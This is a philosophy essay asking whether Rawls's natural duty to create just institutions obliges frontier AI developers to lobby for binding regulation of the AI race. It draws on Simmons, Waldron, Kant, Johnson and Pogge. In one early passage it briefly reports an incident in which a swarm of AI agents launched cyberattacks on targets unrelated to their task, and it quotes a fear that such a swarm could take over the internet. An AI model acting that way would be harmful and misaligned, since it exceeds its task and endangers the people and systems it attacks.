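# The Duty to Create Just Institutions, and Whether It Obliges AI Developers to Lobby for Regulation

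## The question and the ideas it rests on

The duty to create just institutions is the idea in political philosophy that people must help set up fair laws and public bodies where their society lacks them, as well as obey those it already has. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) counted this among the duties that everyone has whether or not they agreed to them. He added that it holds at least when a person can meet it without too much burden.

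The idea raises a practical question for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose the people who run one of them think the competition among frontier developers is dangerous. They can slow down alone and risk losing the lead to rivals who worry less. They can keep racing and make their own models as safe as the pace allows. Or they can work for rules that would bind every developer, including their own company. Working for such rules may be shrewd or admirable, but the dispute is over whether the company owes it to anyone. If it does, a developer that believes the race is dangerous and makes no effort to have it regulated does something wrong.

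### The race and the rules

Some leaders of the AI industry believe the race is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of that time. By September 2026 he supported slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which he fears could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves) launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He worries that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve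 months. He thinks commercial incentives make such risks worse by spurring "a race to the bottom".

A harmful race here means competition in which each developer has reason to move faster than is safe because the others do. Suppose a company would like to spend another six months testing a model but expects a rival to release a comparable one in two months. The company has a reason to cut the testing short, and the rival has the same reason, even if neither is reckless or greedy.

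The definition does not cover all competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and they also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A harmful race is also not quite the same as a race based on a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the view that major actors, above all powerful nations, serve their own interests by hurrying to build artificial general intelligence first. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not completely dominate the losers anyway. If that is correct, some racers have misjudged their own interests, and a better argument might slow them down. But in a harmful race as defined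 above, a developer can understand the situation perfectly and still have reason to hurry.

Amodei's plan is a useful guide to what a worried developer can do, because he sorts its parts by who has to act. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. It also asks governments to require the same of its competitors. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress require companies to act together, and Amodei adds that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. Beyond that, he hopes for agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

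Much of this still consists of voluntary commitments, which are promises about safety that a company chooses to make, alone or with other companies, and can later revise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that when OpenAI's leaders asked in November for limits on superintelligence, they wanted the labs to agree on them, with safeguards required before each step up in capability. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it is prepared to update its positions as it learns more, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. That is a reasonable thing for a company to write, but the company still decides whether to change its promises.

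Binding public rules come from a public authority, apply to every developer, and carry penalties. A developer that limits itself voluntarily doesn't know whether its competitors will do the same, but under a binding rule it knows that they face the same limit. As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but there is no federal statute, only bills of the kind that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

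Part of the gap exists because AI advances faster than lawmakers act. In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

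Lobbying here means any attempt by a company to influence law, in public or in private, whether to pass rules or to weaken or block them. It includes testifying to a committee, drafting a bill, publishing a proposal and funding a political group, as well as the private meetings and campaign money the word usually brings to mind. Even a company that asks for regulation attracts suspicion. Amodei says that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to serve the industry they are meant to govern.

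### What Rawls contributes

None of this yet amounts to a duty. To establish one, the argument borrows from Rawls, whose subject was the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions. His examples include legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He cared about how these institutions distribute fundamental rights and duties and divide the advantages of cooperation. He made the basic structure the first subject of justice because its effects are deep and begin early. People born into different positions can expect different lives, and nobody has earned the position they were born into.

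An institution can be influential without being part of the basic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives religion as an example, since many societies manage without a shared religion, but none could last long without rules of property or some way to settle disputes. Rawls admitted that the concept of the basic structure is "somewhat vague" and warned that principles suited to it might not suit the rules of private associations. A law on what AI companies may build looks more like part of the economic arrangements on his list than like a club's rules, although a rule for one industry is a small part of those arrangements.

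Rawls devised a thought experiment, the original position, to work out which principles should govern the basic structure. In it, people must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, wealth, talents or even their idea of a good life, though they keep general knowledge of economics, psychology and the other sciences. Because nobody can choose principles that favour themselves, Rawls considered whatever principles they would agree on to be fair.

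The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Rawls, explains the veil through a comparison with John Locke's social contract, in which people know exactly who they are. Women, and men without enough property, might then rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of living under a government, and the result would be a monarchy in which only a small class of propertied men can vote. The veil prevents that bargain by hiding from people who they are. In the case of AI, people behind it would not know whether they would run a frontier developer, work for one, buy from one, or just live in a world where one had made a serious mistake.

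The meeting is hypothetical, as Rawls acknowledged. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements cannot bind anyone. Rawls's defenders usually answer that the original position creates no new commitments and only helps people see what their own convictions about justice already commit them to. For the same reason, a company's reply that it never signed anything would be irrelevant.

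The people in the original position choose principles for institutions first and then principles for individuals. Rawls divided the requirements on individuals into obligations and natural duties, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI developers. People take on obligations voluntarily, for example by making a promise, marrying, accepting public office or joining a game. The rules of an institution or practice define what an obligation requires, and people normally owe it to the particular individuals who cooperate with them. Natural duties bind people whether or not they agreed to them or joined anything. Rawls's examples are the duties to help someone in need or danger, not to injure and not to cause unnecessary suffering. He remarked that people can't excuse cruelty by saying they never promised not to be cruel. According to *Natural duties* (2015), an entry in the Rawls lexicon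 edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, these duties are "natural" because people owe them to persons generally and no institution's rules define their content.

A developer that has published safety commitments may have taken on obligations by doing so. But a developer that has promised nothing has no obligations of that kind, and one that has kept every promise may have met them all. Obligations are also a poor starting point when an institution is missing, because what they require is defined by existing practices. The argument therefore starts from a natural duty. It must also account for the duties that come with a job, such as an executive's duties to shareholders. *Natural duty of justice* (2014), from the same lexicon, distinguishes these from natural duties because an office may be morally indefensible, in which case its duties need not have any moral force.

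The duty at issue is what Rawls called the natural duty of justice. One half of it is to support just institutions that exist. The other half, here called the institution-building duty, is to "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when people can do so without too much cost to themselves (the cost limit). For most of his book Rawls assumed a society in which everyone acts justly, and he set aside the question of how to act when others do not. Others have since applied the duty to such cases. Valentini (2021), in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, observes that many theorists treat it as a "normative bridge". On this view, principles of justice apply first to institutions like the state, and the duty extends their demands to individuals where those institutions are unjust or do not exist. A claim that AI developers must help to build a missing regulator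 relies on the duty in the same way.

### Duties owed to someone

A directed duty is owed to someone in particular, who may demand that it be met and is wronged if it is breached. De Kenessey (2024) gives the example of a person who stomps on someone else's sand castle for pleasure. That person has done wrong, and has also wronged the castle's owner.

Philosophers disagree about what it means to owe a duty to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes interest theories, on which a duty to you is tied to what is good for you, from standing theories, on which it gives you control, which might be a right to demand what you are owed or a power to release the other person from the duty. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* contains a proposal based on what happens after a breach, when the person who was owed the duty is the proper recipient of apology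 and redress and has the power to forgive. An interview in Knowledge at Wharton illustrates this with a promise that Jay-Z breaks to Beyoncé. She can reasonably be angry, seek an apology and decide whether to forgive him. A stranger who heard about it might think less of Jay-Z, but would have nothing to forgive.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument that frontier developers must lobby for regulation runs as follows.

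1. Everyone has a duty to further just institutions where they are missing.
2. Companies, and not only the people who work for them, can hold this duty.
3. The AI race is a gap of this kind, and only binding public rules can fill it.
4. Working for such rules does not cost a frontier developer too much.
5. So frontier developers must work for binding public rules on the race.

The duty in the opening premise is general and binds a bus driver as much as Anthropic. Rawls wrote it for individual people, whom he called "equal moral persons", so the argument needs a separate claim to reach companies. The premise about the race combines two claims, and a critic could accept that nothing now keeps the race safe but still think that an agreement among the labs would work as well as a law.

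The argument includes a premise about cost because, in Rawls's theory, people have a natural duty to bring about a great good when they can do so relatively easily, but considerable cost to themselves releases them from it. Bringing about the good anyway is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. If campaigning for rules would ruin a developer, that developer could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still reject the conclusion.

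If AI developers have a duty to lobby for regulation, a developer violates it by staying out of the debate over regulation or by fighting every binding rule anyone proposes. The duty does not require a developer to stop building models, slow down on its own or back any particular bill, so a company could fulfill it while racing its competitors as hard as ever.

The five steps do not settle to whom a developer owes this work. Rawls thought that people owe natural duties "to persons generally", which could mean that every person has a claim on the developer, or that no one in particular does. If the duty is directed, a developer that does nothing wrongs identifiable people, perhaps the public that bears the risk or the rivals who would slow down if the rules covered everyone. Those people may demand that it do better and expect an apology if it fails. If the duty is not directed, the developer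 still acts wrongly, but nobody has the standing to release it from the duty or forgive it.

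## Rawls's natural duty of justice

### The two clauses and the cost limit

Rawls states the natural duty of justice in section 19 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he introduces the natural duties, and again in section 51, where he argues for them. Both versions include a duty to help create just institutions and a duty to comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us".

Only the duty to help create just institutions has a cost limit, and Rawls words that limit in two ways. In section 19 the duty holds at least when people can meet it "without too much cost" to themselves, and in section 51 at least when they can meet it "with little cost". He may not have intended a difference, but it matters for a frontier developer. Suppose that supporting a strict licensing law would lose a company a tenth of its revenue for two years. That is more than a little cost, but it might not be too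 much if the law would remove a serious chance of catastrophe.

The words "at least" make low cost enough for the duty to hold, but leave open whether it still holds when the cost is higher. Other remarks in section 19 point in both directions. Rawls limits the duty to help someone in danger by "excessive risk or loss", which is a comparison, as "too much cost" is. But he exempts people from the duty to bring about a great good when the cost to them is considerable, without any such comparison. The text is clear that a developer can't refuse to send a witness to a hearing because of the airfare, and that it need not bankrupt itself. It does not settle whether the duty covers a rule that is expensive but affordable, which is probably the kind of rule that would slow a race.

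The compliance clause has no cost limit, so expense does not exempt a company from following a just law that applies to it, although Rawls allows that a weightier moral consideration can override a duty like this one. A company that finds a proposed rule expensive may therefore be excused from helping it pass but not from complying once it does. This gives the company little incentive to support the rule.

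In section 51 Rawls describes a duty to "assist in the establishment" of just arrangements. The word "assist" sets a modest standard, since a developer that drafted a sound bill and argued for it in public would have met it even if the legislature voted the bill down.

### Why people in the original position would choose it

Section 51 also contains Rawls's argument for the duty. The people in the original position have already chosen two principles of justice for their institutions. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity and only if they benefit the least advantaged. They now need principles for individuals, and Rawls compares the natural duty with two alternatives. One is the principle of utility, which requires each person to do whatever produces the most satisfaction, in total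 or on average. The other is a duty to comply with just institutions that binds only people who have done something voluntary, such as promising to obey or accepting benefits.

Rawls rejects the principle of utility as a standard for individuals because it would clash with the principles of justice that the parties have already chosen for institutions. If a bill would make most people slightly better off by taking a basic liberty away from a small group, the two principles of justice would require a legislator to vote against it, but the principle of utility might require a vote in favour. In that case, a society that applied the two principles to its laws and utility to its lawmakers would give the legislator contradictory instructions. Rawls thinks the simplest remedy is to use the two principles for both, so that individuals have a duty to support and further the arrangements that satisfy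 them.

A duty that depends on consent is harder to dismiss, because it seems to protect people's freedom. Rawls replies that requiring consent would add no protection. The two principles already guarantee the equal liberties, and the natural duty binds people only to just institutions, so nobody needs to withhold consent to escape an unjust one. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, which rejects most of the standard explanations of why people must obey the state, Simmons (1979) objects that a consent requirement also protects people from being bound to a government they find unsuitable for reasons other than injustice.

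Rawls's other reply concerns stability. Two temptations can undermine just institutions once they exist. One is selfish, since a taxpayer enjoys clean streets whether or not he pays, and very little of what he pays comes back to him. The other also affects people with a sense of justice, who are willing to do their part only if they believe that others will do theirs. This worry is strongest when keeping the rules while others break them is dangerous. Rawls's example is disarmament, where mutual fear can keep even those who are just in permanent hostility. Public institutions remove the selfish temptation, and once people know that nobody gains by cheating, they no longer fear being the only honest ones.

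If duties to institutions depended on voluntary acts, people would have to wonder which of their fellow citizens had performed the act, and the state might have to rely more on force. Rawls also doubts that anyone can say in what sense people voluntarily accept the benefits of a political system they have lived under since birth, though the lexicon entry *Natural duty of justice* notes that he once held that merely receiving the benefits of just arrangements creates an obligation to obey the law. An unconditional duty avoids these difficulties because everyone has it and everyone knows that everyone has it. Simmons thinks that citizens could reasonably doubt whether an institution binds them merely because it applies to them, in which case the uncertainty would remain.

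The disarmament example resembles the AI race, but in Rawls's argument an institution with enforcement powers calms the fear, and developers have no such institution. His argument from stability is only about maintaining just institutions once they exist, and in section 51 he gives no separate argument for the duty to create them.

His argument for mutual aid, the duty to help people in need, could fill the gap. Rawls observes that the person who receives help usually gains far more than the helper loses, but he puts more weight on the value of living in a society where people know that others will help them. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know whether they will live somewhere with good institutions, so they would want anyone who can help build missing ones with little sacrifice to do so. This also explains why the institution-building duty limits the sacrifice it requires, since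 the arrangement is attractive only while helpers lose much less than others gain. The argument is respectable but thinner than the one Rawls gives for compliance.

### Why most of the literature is about obedience

Philosophers who discuss the natural duty of justice have mostly asked whether it explains why people must obey the law. Valentini remarks that theorists have done little to work out what the duty requires. In his survey *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons suggests that philosophers emphasize obedience because ordinary people constantly face questions about whether to break the speed limit or cheat on their taxes, whereas few, alone or in small groups, can do much about how just their society is.

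Frontier developers are an exception. A company whose chief executive can testify to lawmakers, publish a draft bill and fund a campaign has influence that almost no citizen has. It also works in an industry with few binding rules, so it has little to do under the compliance clause. Valentini divides the duty into complying with just institutions, reforming unjust ones, and building new ones where none exist or the existing ones are too weak. In late 2026, a developer in the United States can comply with the state laws on frontier AI, press for changes if those laws are unjust, and help create the missing federal law.

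Valentini also argues that in a society that taxes the well off too lightly, justice requires rich people to campaign for and support a change in the law, not to give money to the poor on their own while the law stays as it is. By the same reasoning, a developer that slowed down alone would not thereby have met its duty of justice. This follows because the duty is about institutions, though it will seem odd to people who think companies should fix their own conduct before lobbying. A company may have other duties, such as not endangering people, that bear directly on how fast it builds.

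### Simmons's particularity objection

The best-known objection to Rawls's duty is that it does not tie anyone to a particular country. Most people believe they owe their own state a kind of support that they do not owe to others. In his 1979 book, Simmons says any theory of political obligation must explain this, a condition he calls the "particularity requirement". A duty to support just institutions because they are just fails to meet it. In his later survey, Simmons gives the example that just Swedish institutions deserve support as much as just American ones do, and for the same reason.

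Rawls seems to have an answer in the phrase "apply to us", since Swedish law does not normally apply to an American. Simmons asks what the phrase means. He imagines that some people in Montana set up a perfectly fair Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, finds philosophers jobs and pays them unemployment benefits. It then expands eastward and asks him for dues. The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers and he is one, but he does not think he has a duty to pay.

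In a second version, social pressure has forced all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces its rules with a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians". Someone who grows up there lives under the Institute much as most people live under a state. Simmons still sees no duty to comply, because growing up somewhere is not something a person does. He thinks the philosopher becomes obligated only by agreeing to the rules, holding office in the Institute or willingly accepting substantial benefits from it. But then the agreement or acceptance creates the obligation, and the natural duty of justice adds nothing.

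Simmons, the most prominent critic of Rawls's duty, concludes that Rawls should drop the words "apply to us" and, with them, the whole compliance clause. This leaves a duty to support just institutions and help form them, wherever they are, so long as this involves no great inconvenience. Simmons accepts that people have this duty, and he writes that he has "no quarrel" with the institution-building clause, on which the argument about AI developers relies.

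The objection still raises another problem for that argument, because a developer that must help to form just institutions wherever they are missing has no obvious place to begin. Simmons thinks that people have only a practical reason to support nearby institutions first, just as they do to help nearby people in need first.

### Waldron's reply

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, defends Rawls by arguing that a principle of justice can be limited in range. In his example, a man named Hobbes has five children and one cake, and decides that each child should get an equal slice. Calvin, watching from next door, points out that he is a child too. Hobbes replies that the principle covers only his own children, which is fair if Calvin's parents have already served cake at home.

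Waldron argues that states can be just in the same limited way, provided that the limit can be justified. His justification comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a common legal order. Without one, even well-meaning people will disagree about what justice requires and fight. Conflicts are most frequent and most dangerous between neighbours, so people should settle those first rather than wait for a worldwide arrangement. Any such settlement is provisional, and as people come to affect others further away, they must extend the legal order to include them.

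This gives "apply to us" a meaning that does not depend on consent. A New Zealander is an insider to New Zealand's institutions because their purpose includes doing justice to her claims alongside those of other New Zealanders, and she must accept their rulings. A Frenchman in Paris is an outsider, but he still has a duty not to undermine them. Waldron's example is the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing an activist. French officials then obstructed the police investigation and persuaded the British and American governments to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release the agents. Most people think this interference was wrong even apart from the bombing. Waldron thinks only a duty that everyone owes to just institutions everywhere can explain why, since the officials in Paris had never agreed to New Zealand's laws.

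An institution has a claim on people's support only if it is just, able to do its job, and legitimate, by which Waldron means that there is good reason to recognise it rather than any rival. Often several schemes would be equally just, and what matters is that people settle on one of them, as they do when choosing which side of the road to drive on. A developer that says it favours regulation but opposes a particular bill therefore needs to show that the bill is less just than its preferred version, not merely different.

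Waldron argues that the Montana Institute runs itself fairly but does nothing that justice requires. Philosophers can refuse to pay because nobody wrongs them by leaving them without a job agency. If the Institute instead gave homeless people help that justice demanded, and no other body provided it, he thinks people might have a duty to contribute money. Similarly, an industry body has no claim on an AI developer merely because it treats its members fairly, but a regulator that prevented some companies from risking other people's lives might have one. Anyone relying on Rawls's text would still have to show that taking such risks violates his two principles, which mention liberty, opportunity and the least advantaged but not safety.

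### Whose rules a worldwide company must further

Rawls designed his principles for a society he imagined as closed off from all others. His text is therefore little help with a company that operates across borders, such as an AI developer with headquarters in San Francisco and customers in Paris, Lagos and Auckland. Simmons and Waldron are more helpful.

Waldron's account has clearer implications for compliance. In a footnote, he considers a French company temporarily doing business in New Zealand. If the rules that allocate cases between countries send a dispute to a New Zealand court, and the court decides it justly, the company must accept the decision as a New Zealander would. An AI developer that sells to New Zealanders every day has an even closer connection to the country. Rawls supports this in section 52, where he allows that people who use an institution bring themselves under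 its rules and so extend their natural duties. The developer must therefore comply with just AI laws in every country where it sells. Simmons could reach much the same result through the developer's choice to enter each market.

A company can have duties under several legal systems at once. Luo (2018), in *Political obligation as a moral necessity*, points out that a traveller may have to obey the laws of both her home state and the state she is visiting. This becomes a problem when the duties conflict. As Simmons notes, nobody can obey a government that forbids dealings with Iraq and also meet whatever obligations they might owe to Iraq. Rawls admits that he has no general method for ranking conflicting duties.

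The duty not to undermine just institutions applies everywhere, including countries where the developer has no customers. If the developer disliked a fair AI law in a small country and asked the US government to threaten tariffs until that country repealed it, its conduct would resemble what the French officials did to New Zealand.

Helping to create new rules is the hardest part. On Simmons's version of the duty, the developer should work wherever its efforts would achieve the most without too great a burden. That will usually be its home state, where it has staff and contacts and officials will listen to it, but it should work in another country or through an international body if that offered a better chance. On Waldron's version, where the developer should work depends on whom it cannot avoid affecting. Luo also relies on Kant's idea of people who live side by side, and argues against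 Simmons that the tie between a person and a legal system need not be citizenship. This is an advantage when applying the duty to companies, because a company can change where it is incorporated without changing whom its products might harm.

By that test the rules should eventually be international. If an out-of-control swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, as Amodei fears, then the company already lives side by side with nearly everyone. But Kant's advice was to settle the closest conflicts first, and an American developer's closest conflicts are with other American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all fall under a federal law. So the developer should work for rules at home, in a form that other countries could join or copy. It should not oppose a national law because only a global treaty would solve the problem, since that amounts to staying in the state of nature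 until everyone is ready to leave it. The objection that foreign rivals would then pull ahead is serious, but it concerns how much the developer would have to sacrifice.

In most countries where it sells, the developer would do enough by complying with just laws and leaving lawmakers free to write them. Campaigning in every country would be expensive, and Waldron warns that too many separate schemes can destroy the assurance that makes common rules worth having.

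A home-state law leaves some people with a complaint, though. Waldron considers a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's institutions because he wants a wider principle that would also count his claims, and suspects there may be no moral basis for condemning him. Someone in Dhaka who bears the risks of American AI, and whose interests American law ignores, is in a similar position. A developer that stopped working for wider rules once Congress had acted would have no good answer to her complaint.

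## Other grounds for a duty to build institutions

A developer can accept what Rawls says about institutions and still resist the conclusion about AI, either by appealing to his limit on cost or by pointing out that his two principles do not mention safety. Other philosophers have argued for a duty to build institutions without using the original position, and a company that can answer Rawls may not be able to answer them. Kant starts from people's inability to avoid affecting one another. Baylor Johnson argues that restraint is futile when nobody else joins in. Thomas Pogge relies on the duty not to harm, and Iris Marion Young on the part that ordinary people play in unjust systems.

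### Kant and the state of nature

Kant's argument is in sections 41 to 44 of the *Doctrine of Right*, titled *Science of Right* in an older English translation. The book was first published in February 1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. Kant's state of nature is life without public law. It can contain families and other private associations, but no court with the authority to settle a dispute. Waldron relied on the duty to leave this condition, stated in section 42, when he defended Rawls.

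The duty binds even well-meaning people, because when two of them disagree about who owns a field, neither can settle the matter for both. Kant's reason, in section 46, is that someone who decides a matter for another person always risks wronging him, whereas people wrong no one through a law that all of them make for all. Until they have such a law, they own things only provisionally.

People in the state of nature also lack assurance that others will respect their possessions. Kant holds that nobody has to respect other people's possessions unless they guarantee to respect his, and that he need not wait to be robbed before acting on this. In *Force and Freedom*, a study of Kant's political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) identifies three defects in the state of nature and argues that morality requires public powers to remedy them, even though no private person has such powers.

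For Kant, even involuntary contact with other people is enough to trigger the duty. He sets no limit on how much it can demand, and he thinks people may force anyone who refuses to join them under a common law. In *Theory and Practice*, he calls people's right under coercive public laws the highest formal condition of all their other external duties. That may be why he does not weigh the duty against the burden of fulfilling it.

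In section 42, Kant says that people who intend to stay in lawless freedom do each other no injustice even when they fight, because whatever is permissible for one is permissible for the other. But they are "in the highest state of wrong" for being willing to live that way. By analogy, Anthropic does OpenAI no wrong by matching its pace, but both do wrong if they are content for the AI race to have no rules. Kant's argument also covers only what the companies do to each other. A nurse in Ohio threatens no AI company, so the companies' distrust of each other does not justify putting her at risk.

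The analogy is weaker than it looks, because developers already live under states. If Google stole Anthropic's code, a court could rule on it. The United States lacks a particular statute, but Kant would not call that a state of nature. Waldron treats the duty as a reason to extend the law whenever people come into new conflicts. This version fits the domestic case better, but it is looser. Kant gives the power to make law to the united will of the people. He also wanted a public sphere that could criticise the state and prompt reform, as a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. This supports a company's freedom to argue for a law, but it is weak grounds for a duty to do so.

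Kant's argument fits relations between countries more closely, since an American and a Chinese developer have no common legislature or court that both must obey. Kant says in section 43 that nations, like individuals, need a common legal constitution because they influence one another, and that a failure of law at the international level would eventually undermine law within each state. But governments are the parties who must leave this state of nature, and a company cannot sign a treaty. It can at most press its own government to negotiate one or, failing that, not lobby against the attempt.

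A company might also object that Kant's neighbours cannot avoid one another on a finite globe, whereas it can choose not to train frontier models. This objection has limited force, because the people affected by the company's products cannot opt out in the same way.

### Johnson and the futility of holding back alone

Kant lets people carry on as before until they have a guarantee from others. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, reaches a similar view about pollution and other overuse of shared resources. The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin, who imagined herders sharing a pasture. If the pasture holds 200 animals, a herder who adds one more gets all of its milk and wool and bears about one two-hundredth of the damage to the grass. If she removes one, she loses all its milk and wool for about one two-hundredth of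 the improvement, and a neighbour may then put another animal in its place.

Johnson thinks most people would tell the herder to cut her herd to the size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, whatever the others do. He disagrees because no single herd is large enough to ruin the pasture, so the only reason to cut one is to help save the pasture. If cutting her herd alone has no reasonable chance of doing that, she has no moral reason to make the sacrifice.

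Johnson tests this against an example in which many people each throw a pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and no one can save the victim by refusing to throw, yet throwing seems wrong. His main reply is that people's shared moral beliefs already amount to a collective agreement against contributing to an innocent person's death. Herders have no agreement yet about how much each may graze, because until recently the pasture could support them all. He adds that the obligation to refuse is stronger when refusing requires little sacrifice, and that he would partly excuse people who threw pebbles because a dictator had threatened their families.

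The herder still has a duty to work for a collective agreement. For modern environmental problems, Johnson expects this to be legislation or a treaty, with monitoring and penalties. Campaigning for one avoids the problem that makes lone restraint futile, since nobody can take the benefits of her campaign the way a neighbour can use the grass she saves. She can also talk to the other herders, warn them and propose terms. Johnson derives the duty from a general obligation to promote the common good. He calls it an imperfect duty, Kant's term, because no one can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires.

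He also applies his argument to companies. He says people cannot expect a firm to take on costly environmental protection voluntarily, because the competitive disadvantage might threaten its survival, but that firms deserve condemnation if they actively oppose agreements that would "level the playing field". Applied to AI safety, this comes very close to the conclusion that developers must lobby for rules. A developer may keep pace with its rivals, but it must work for rules that cover all of them and does wrong by fighting such rules.

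The substitution has a serious flaw. Johnson excludes cases in which one user could ruin the commons alone, and frontier AI may be such a case. If a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, it could come from a single company's model. That company would have the ordinary duty not to endanger people, whatever its rivals were doing. Johnson's argument for carrying on covers only the danger that comes from the companies' combined pace, for example when each cuts a few weeks of testing because the others have. Climate ethicists rarely have to draw this distinction. Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, notes that one person's emissions have virtually no impact on the problem, which makes a duty to cut them hard to justify before large-scale collective action.

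### Hourdequin's objection

The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected in a 2010 article that Johnson had separated politics from personal conduct too sharply. She argues that he treats people as isolated, calculating individuals, whereas a Confucian view would see them as bound up in relationships and able to influence one another. She also appeals to integrity, which "recommends congruence between one's actions and positions at the personal and political level". Someone who campaigns against climate change but wastes fuel at home lacks integrity, as would a plantation owner who called for abolition but kept his slaves. *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hedberg 2018) develops the integrity argument in detail.

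Hedberg exempts people who are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect. He also allows Al Gore to fly around giving climate talks, since those flights are part of an effort to cut emissions on a much larger scale. AI developers might claim Gore's exemption, arguing that they must build frontier models to have any influence over the rules. That argument might justify staying near the frontier, but it would be harder to use it to justify shortening a particular safety test, unless the shorter test actually helped the developer's campaign for regulation.

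Johnson replied in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011). He conceded that people are obliged to reduce their emissions, but not to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. They owe limited reductions, to support their primary duty of organising collective schemes. This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because in 2003 he had already given reasons for cutting back alone. Campaigners may need to do so to convince others that they are sincere, and people who try a new way of living, which he called "pioneering", can find out which changes are workable.

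Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, replied that individual emissions cuts can do more than this because they communicate a willingness to cooperate, and collective action problems are easier to solve among people who trust others to reciprocate. By then the two agreed that some personal restraint is obligatory and disagreed mainly about how far it spurs wider change.

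Her side of the argument is probably stronger for AI companies than for motorists. There are only a few frontier developers, they watch each other closely, and rivals would notice if one of them delayed by six months. But a rival that did not reciprocate would gain a lead, a risk that motorists don't face. Johnson's middle position seems reasonable for developers, at least where the danger comes from the general pace of development. On this view, a company should hold back enough to make its advocacy credible and to show that the rules it wants are workable. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators ongoing access, while it asks governments to require the same of its competitors, is pioneering in Johnson's sense.

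Hedberg also applies the integrity argument in reverse, reasoning from personal commitments to political ones. In an American survey he cites, 72 per cent of respondents thought it important to share cars or use public transport, although only 10 per cent said they often or always did. Far more people accept that they should live greener lives than contact politicians about the climate, so he suggests appealing to their personal commitment to argue for political action. By the same reasoning, a developer that has published safety commitments because it thinks the AI race endangers people should also want rules that bind its rivals. The argument does not apply to a developer that professes no such concern.

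### Pogge, Kahn and the duty not to harm

Johnson's duty comes from a general obligation to promote the common good, so in principle it binds ordinary citizens as well as companies like OpenAI. A developer might also say that it has harmed no one, and that a duty to promote good things is weaker than a duty not to do harm.

Pogge based his account of world poverty on the duty not to harm. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) he argued that citizens of rich countries, through their governments, help to impose a global economic order that foreseeably keeps many people in severe poverty, although a feasible alternative would avoid much of it. Under the present order, for example, a group that seizes power by force can sell the country's oil and borrow in the country's name, which makes coups more attractive. On this view, people who help to impose such an order harm its victims, and they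 violate a negative duty (a duty not to do something) unless they make reasonable efforts to protect the victims and reform the order. The burden of campaigning for reform is therefore a weaker excuse for them than for someone who merely fails to help.

Whether Pogge's argument applies to AI developers depends on whether they impose the race or only enter it. Imposing an order means upholding rules that other people have to live under. In the United States, legislatures decide what an AI company may build, and a company that starts training models did not make those rules. Similarly, a shopkeeper who opens across the road from another shop makes life harder for its owner without imposing capitalism on him. But a company that spends money to defeat a safety bill helps keep the existing rules in place, so Pogge's argument applies to it much more directly. A developer that stays silent is somewhere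 in between. Pogge's argument therefore gives developers a stronger reason not to lobby against rules than to lobby for them.

Pogge also wrote about poverty that already exists, whereas the harm from an AI race is mostly a risk. People who regard exposure to a serious risk as a harm in itself will not see this difference as a problem, but Pogge's account alone does not establish their view.

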